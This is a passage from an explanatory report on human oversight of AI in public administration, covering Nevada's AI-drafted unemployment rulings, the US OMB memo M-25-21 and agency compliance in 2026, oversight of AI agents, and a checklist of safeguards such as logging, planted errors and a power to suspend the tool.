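- In the mixed cases people decide alone by default, and the agency may add the tool only where research shows that it helps.

Nevada's unemployment appeals would be a mixed case at best, since a referee has to decide whether to believe the hotel cleaner or her manager. The state would have to test the drafting tool with laypeople in a laboratory, then with referees, and keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology. Federal agencies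 could use the notice-and-comment procedure they already follow for regulations.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) advises American states to decide whether to use AI at all before discussing how to use it.

An obvious objection is the staff time these tests would take. If each took 1,000 hours, testing the 445 federal uses that agencies labelled high-impact in 2025 would occupy about 270 full-time staff for a year. Agencies that buy the same product could share some results, but results from a test of Nevada's referees are of little use for judging officers who have never met the claimant.

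Delay may matter more, because notice and comment can take years, during which people wait for decisions and the supplier replaces the model. Public pressure can also end the use of a good tool, as it did with Flint's pipe-finding software. Where officials often make poor decisions, as in British asylum cases, a rule that keeps people deciding alone until a tool proves itself can preserve a bad system. The existing procedure never had to pass such a test. A fairer rule would make the agency publish the error rate of its current procedure alongside the tool's.

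Green's evidence is also old, mostly from risk scores and facial recognition before 2022. Current language models are far more capable, which weakens his case against the tools more than his case against relying on oversight. A better tool makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs had much the same weakness with generative AI as with older tools.

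### Adding a person to cure a machine's faults

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains why lawmakers keep turning to human reviewers: they expect a flexible person to make up for rigid software. This expectation draws on lists of what people do better than machines, and the reverse, such as the one the psychologist Paul Fitts made for air traffic control in 1951. Engineers call these lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and the paper calls the lawmakers' mistake the *MABA-MABA trap*. A person and a machine together form a new system with faults of its own. The person may slow the software down without improving it, or the software may work too fast for the person to think.

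Human review may leave many of an automated system's errors in place, as it did at Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency's MIDAS system accused people of benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of the accused never checked, and took money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not explain the whole gap. Reviewers also could not fix the unread mailboxes. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

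Crootof and colleagues think regulators seldom decide what they want the person for. They identify nine possible roles. The other columns below apply them to an unemployment appeal:

| Role | What the referee would do | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Find a wrong fact, an unusual circumstance or a bias | The evidence, time, and authority to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over when the system fails | Practice in writing rulings unaided, and a way to stop the system |
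| Justification | Explain the result to the claimant | Knowledge of what actually led to it |
| Dignity | Treat the claimant as a person with a story | A hearing before the decision |
| Accountability | Answer for a wrong ruling | Real control over the ruling |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody looked, or represent human values | A duty to look, and freedom to object |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No penalty for being slow |
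| "Warm body" | Keep a job that would otherwise disappear | No power over the ruling |
| Interface | Help the claimant deal with the system | Training, and access to the file |

One person can fill several roles, but these may conflict. A referee with a daily quota cannot slow decisions much. One who is kind and listens well may still miss that the draft applies the wrong rule. Justification can even mislead, since a human's involvement could make a ruling more acceptable even when the explanation is false. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved.

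They advise lawmakers to specify what the human is there to do and then regulate the whole system, including its screens, staffing and management, as regulators already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. An agency would then have to state whether its referees are there to correct errors or only to take the blame, and give them enough time if they are expected to correct errors.

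### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system and the organisation behind it.

Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision between the US destroyer *John S. McCain* and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had proved unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards. One station could then take over the steering from another without the crew noticing, because the message on the screen was too small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing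 a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

A referee who signs a draft containing an invented admission could be in the captain's position. The ruling names her but not the people who set her caseload and bought the software. She still bears some blame, because she could have read the transcript. Green would reduce an official's blame when the agency had no evidence that anyone could do the checking it asked for.

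### The "principal basis" test in US agencies

Most US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It replaced a Biden administration memo but kept many of its safeguards. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls both memos "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can follow.

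The safeguards apply to *high-impact* AI. A use is high-impact if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, safety or access to important government services. It can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the safeguards just by having an official sign off. According to a footnote, however, AI can be part of such a decision without being a principal basis for it.

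An agency with a high-impact use must do seven things:

1. test the AI before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool;
3. monitor performance and harm;
4. train and assess the staff who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. offer timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
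7. take feedback from users and the public.

If the agency does not comply, it must stop using the AI. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt.

The memo does not define "suitable" oversight or set a minimum time per case. An agency could assess staff by planting errors in their work, but it could also give them a quiz. The memo creates no rights for the public, and it does not bind states, so the hotel cleaner in Nevada could not rely on it.

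Its central test is also somewhat circular, because whether an output is a principal basis depends on how much officials rely on it. An agency that believes its officials weigh a summary carefully can classify the tool as low-impact and then skip the tests that might show otherwise. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this by looking at a tool's intended purpose. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An applicant could still be rejected because a summary left out her best experience.

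### Compliance in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped every use that did not comply. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Justice, Commerce, Health and Homeland Security had posted no updates.

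Waivers were rare, perhaps because agencies could instead reclassify a system as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot. These changes may have been correct, since a general office assistant often has no effect on anyone's rights. But FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that agencies differ widely in what they label high-impact, so the labels are a poor guide to risk. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general told it to classify its AI uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

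Later checks found gaps in agencies' documentation and transparency. Auditors examined five high-impact systems that help the tax authority, the IRS, select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Staff said they had checked the data, but without records nobody else could confirm it. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. The department's high-impact uses include an app that agents use to photograph people and search for a biometric match.

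### Officials who want people out of the loop

While agencies were documenting their human oversight of AI, some of their technology officials were questioning whether they could sustain it. In May 2026 Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, discussed the department's trucking regulator, which handles about 500,000 inspections a year and suspects that many fraudulent companies escape detection. He said people would have to leave the loop for some uses: "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor." FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that he meant low-risk tasks, such as requests for documents, and that he acknowledged the government's duty to explain its decisions.

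In October Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staff and contract cuts, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. He was talking mainly about computer networks, so his remark does not mean that the department will automate decisions about farmers' benefits. Officials at the Department of Energy, the Medicare agency and Customs and Border Protection have defended keeping people involved.

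Saini's argument depends on what the person has to check. At five minutes each, reviewing 500,000 cases would take about 25 full-time staff, which a national agency could probably find. If AI let the agency check something about each of the country's seven million drivers every year, the same review would take about 355 staff. Human review is affordable at the present scale and becomes a limit only if the agency wants to do far more.

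A request for documents may also cause harm if there is a penalty for not answering it. MIDAS began with a questionnaire and did its damage by treating a failure to reply as guilt. A mistake does little harm if a trucking company that misses an automated request only gets a telephone call. But if the company loses its licence, the request is part of a serious decision, and a person should look at the file before the penalty takes effect.

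### What overseeing AI agents would involve

The tools Saini and Rojas described are AI *agents*, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching a database, writing to a company and updating its file. An official who had to approve every step would save little time, so oversight would have to focus on what the agent is allowed to do, the records of its work and its overall results, rather than on each output.

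In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) set out what overseeing AI agents requires. Somebody has to be responsible for each part of an agent that crosses departments. The agency has to test the whole system on the real task, protect it from attack, monitor it as it works, and let independent auditors check all of this. The researchers also interviewed six German officials from six public bodies and found that existing oversight structures suit agents poorly. Legal and security teams typically approved a project at set moments, such as its launch or the addition of new data, and did little afterwards, though an agent may take thousands of actions before the next approval.

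They conclude that the departments using an agent must do much of the daily oversight, with some central control. But the officials also said that staff outside digital units had heavy workloads and few technical skills, and saw new supervisory duties as a burden. The six officials were recruited from one training course, so they cannot represent German government, let alone other governments, though approval followed by neglect is hardly unique to Germany.

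Rojas's own conditions for leaving an agent unattended were minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a sound risk framework. Limiting what an agent can do is especially important because checking samples usually misses rare faults. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 letters a week and officials read a random 200. If 5% are wrong, they will find about ten and can correct the cause. If one in a thousand wrongly threatens to cancel a licence, about ten companies a week will receive the threat, and officials will miss all of those letters in 82% of weeks. It would be safer to prevent the agent from sending any letter that threatens cancellation and have it pass those cases to a person.

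This kind of oversight can keep an agent's error rate low, but no person decides any individual company's case. It therefore suits routine steps better than refusals and penalties.

### A checklist for Nevada's draft rulings

Together, these proposals suggest eight things to check in Nevada's system for drafting unemployment rulings. The last column describes the evidence that each one helps people decide better.

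| Item | What it would mean in Nevada | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The referee can reach any lawful result, whatever the draft says | Weak by itself: most bail judges in one city overrode an algorithm badly |
| Information | She can open the testimony and documents behind each finding | Suggestive: Allegheny's workers had other evidence and caught wrong scores |
| Time | Her caseload lets her read the transcript when in doubt | Indirect: without a time limit, people in one study often read the sources and ignored the AI |
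| Independent first view | She records her view of the facts before the draft opens | Experimental, but with online workers: such measures helped when the AI was wrong |
| Logging | The system keeps her note, the draft and her changes | None on decisions, but records exposed how the humanities grants were cancelled |
| Planted errors | Some drafts contain deliberate mistakes | Good for measuring the catch rate; unproven as a way to raise it |
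| Appeal | The claimant learns that AI drafted the ruling and can contest it | Untested here, and it helps only those who appeal |
| Power to suspend | A named official can switch the tool off | None |

Nevada already has some of this, since referees conduct the hearings and can revise the drafts. When the department investigates a revision, it should examine the draft rather than the referee. Otherwise, referees may learn that accepting the draft causes less trouble.

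Logging needs an explicit rule. The National Archives advised federal agencies in August 2026 that using AI does not automatically create a record they must keep, as Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Nevada can require more. Without the original draft, nobody could tell whether the software or the referee invented an admission.

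Each referee reviews drafts of cases she heard herself, so the department would have to plant errors carefully. It could alter a real draft, perhaps by adding an admission the cleaner never made, and hold the ruling until it had restored the correct text. The department could then use the results to decide whether to suspend the tool. Suppose referees must catch at least half of the wrong drafts to match their old error rate. If they catch 38 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 29% and 48%, and the department should suspend the tool. If they catch 45, the range is 35% to 55%, and the result is unclear. The department should decide what to do in that case before a backlog can influence its choice.

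FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece, also says that someone must be able to suspend a system. Nevada could give that power to the committee it promised would check the tool every quarter. But the state must also keep enough referees to decide appeals without the tool. If the department achieved the 75% time saving it has claimed, cut its staff to match and then switched the tool off, the remaining referees could decide only about a quarter of the appeals.
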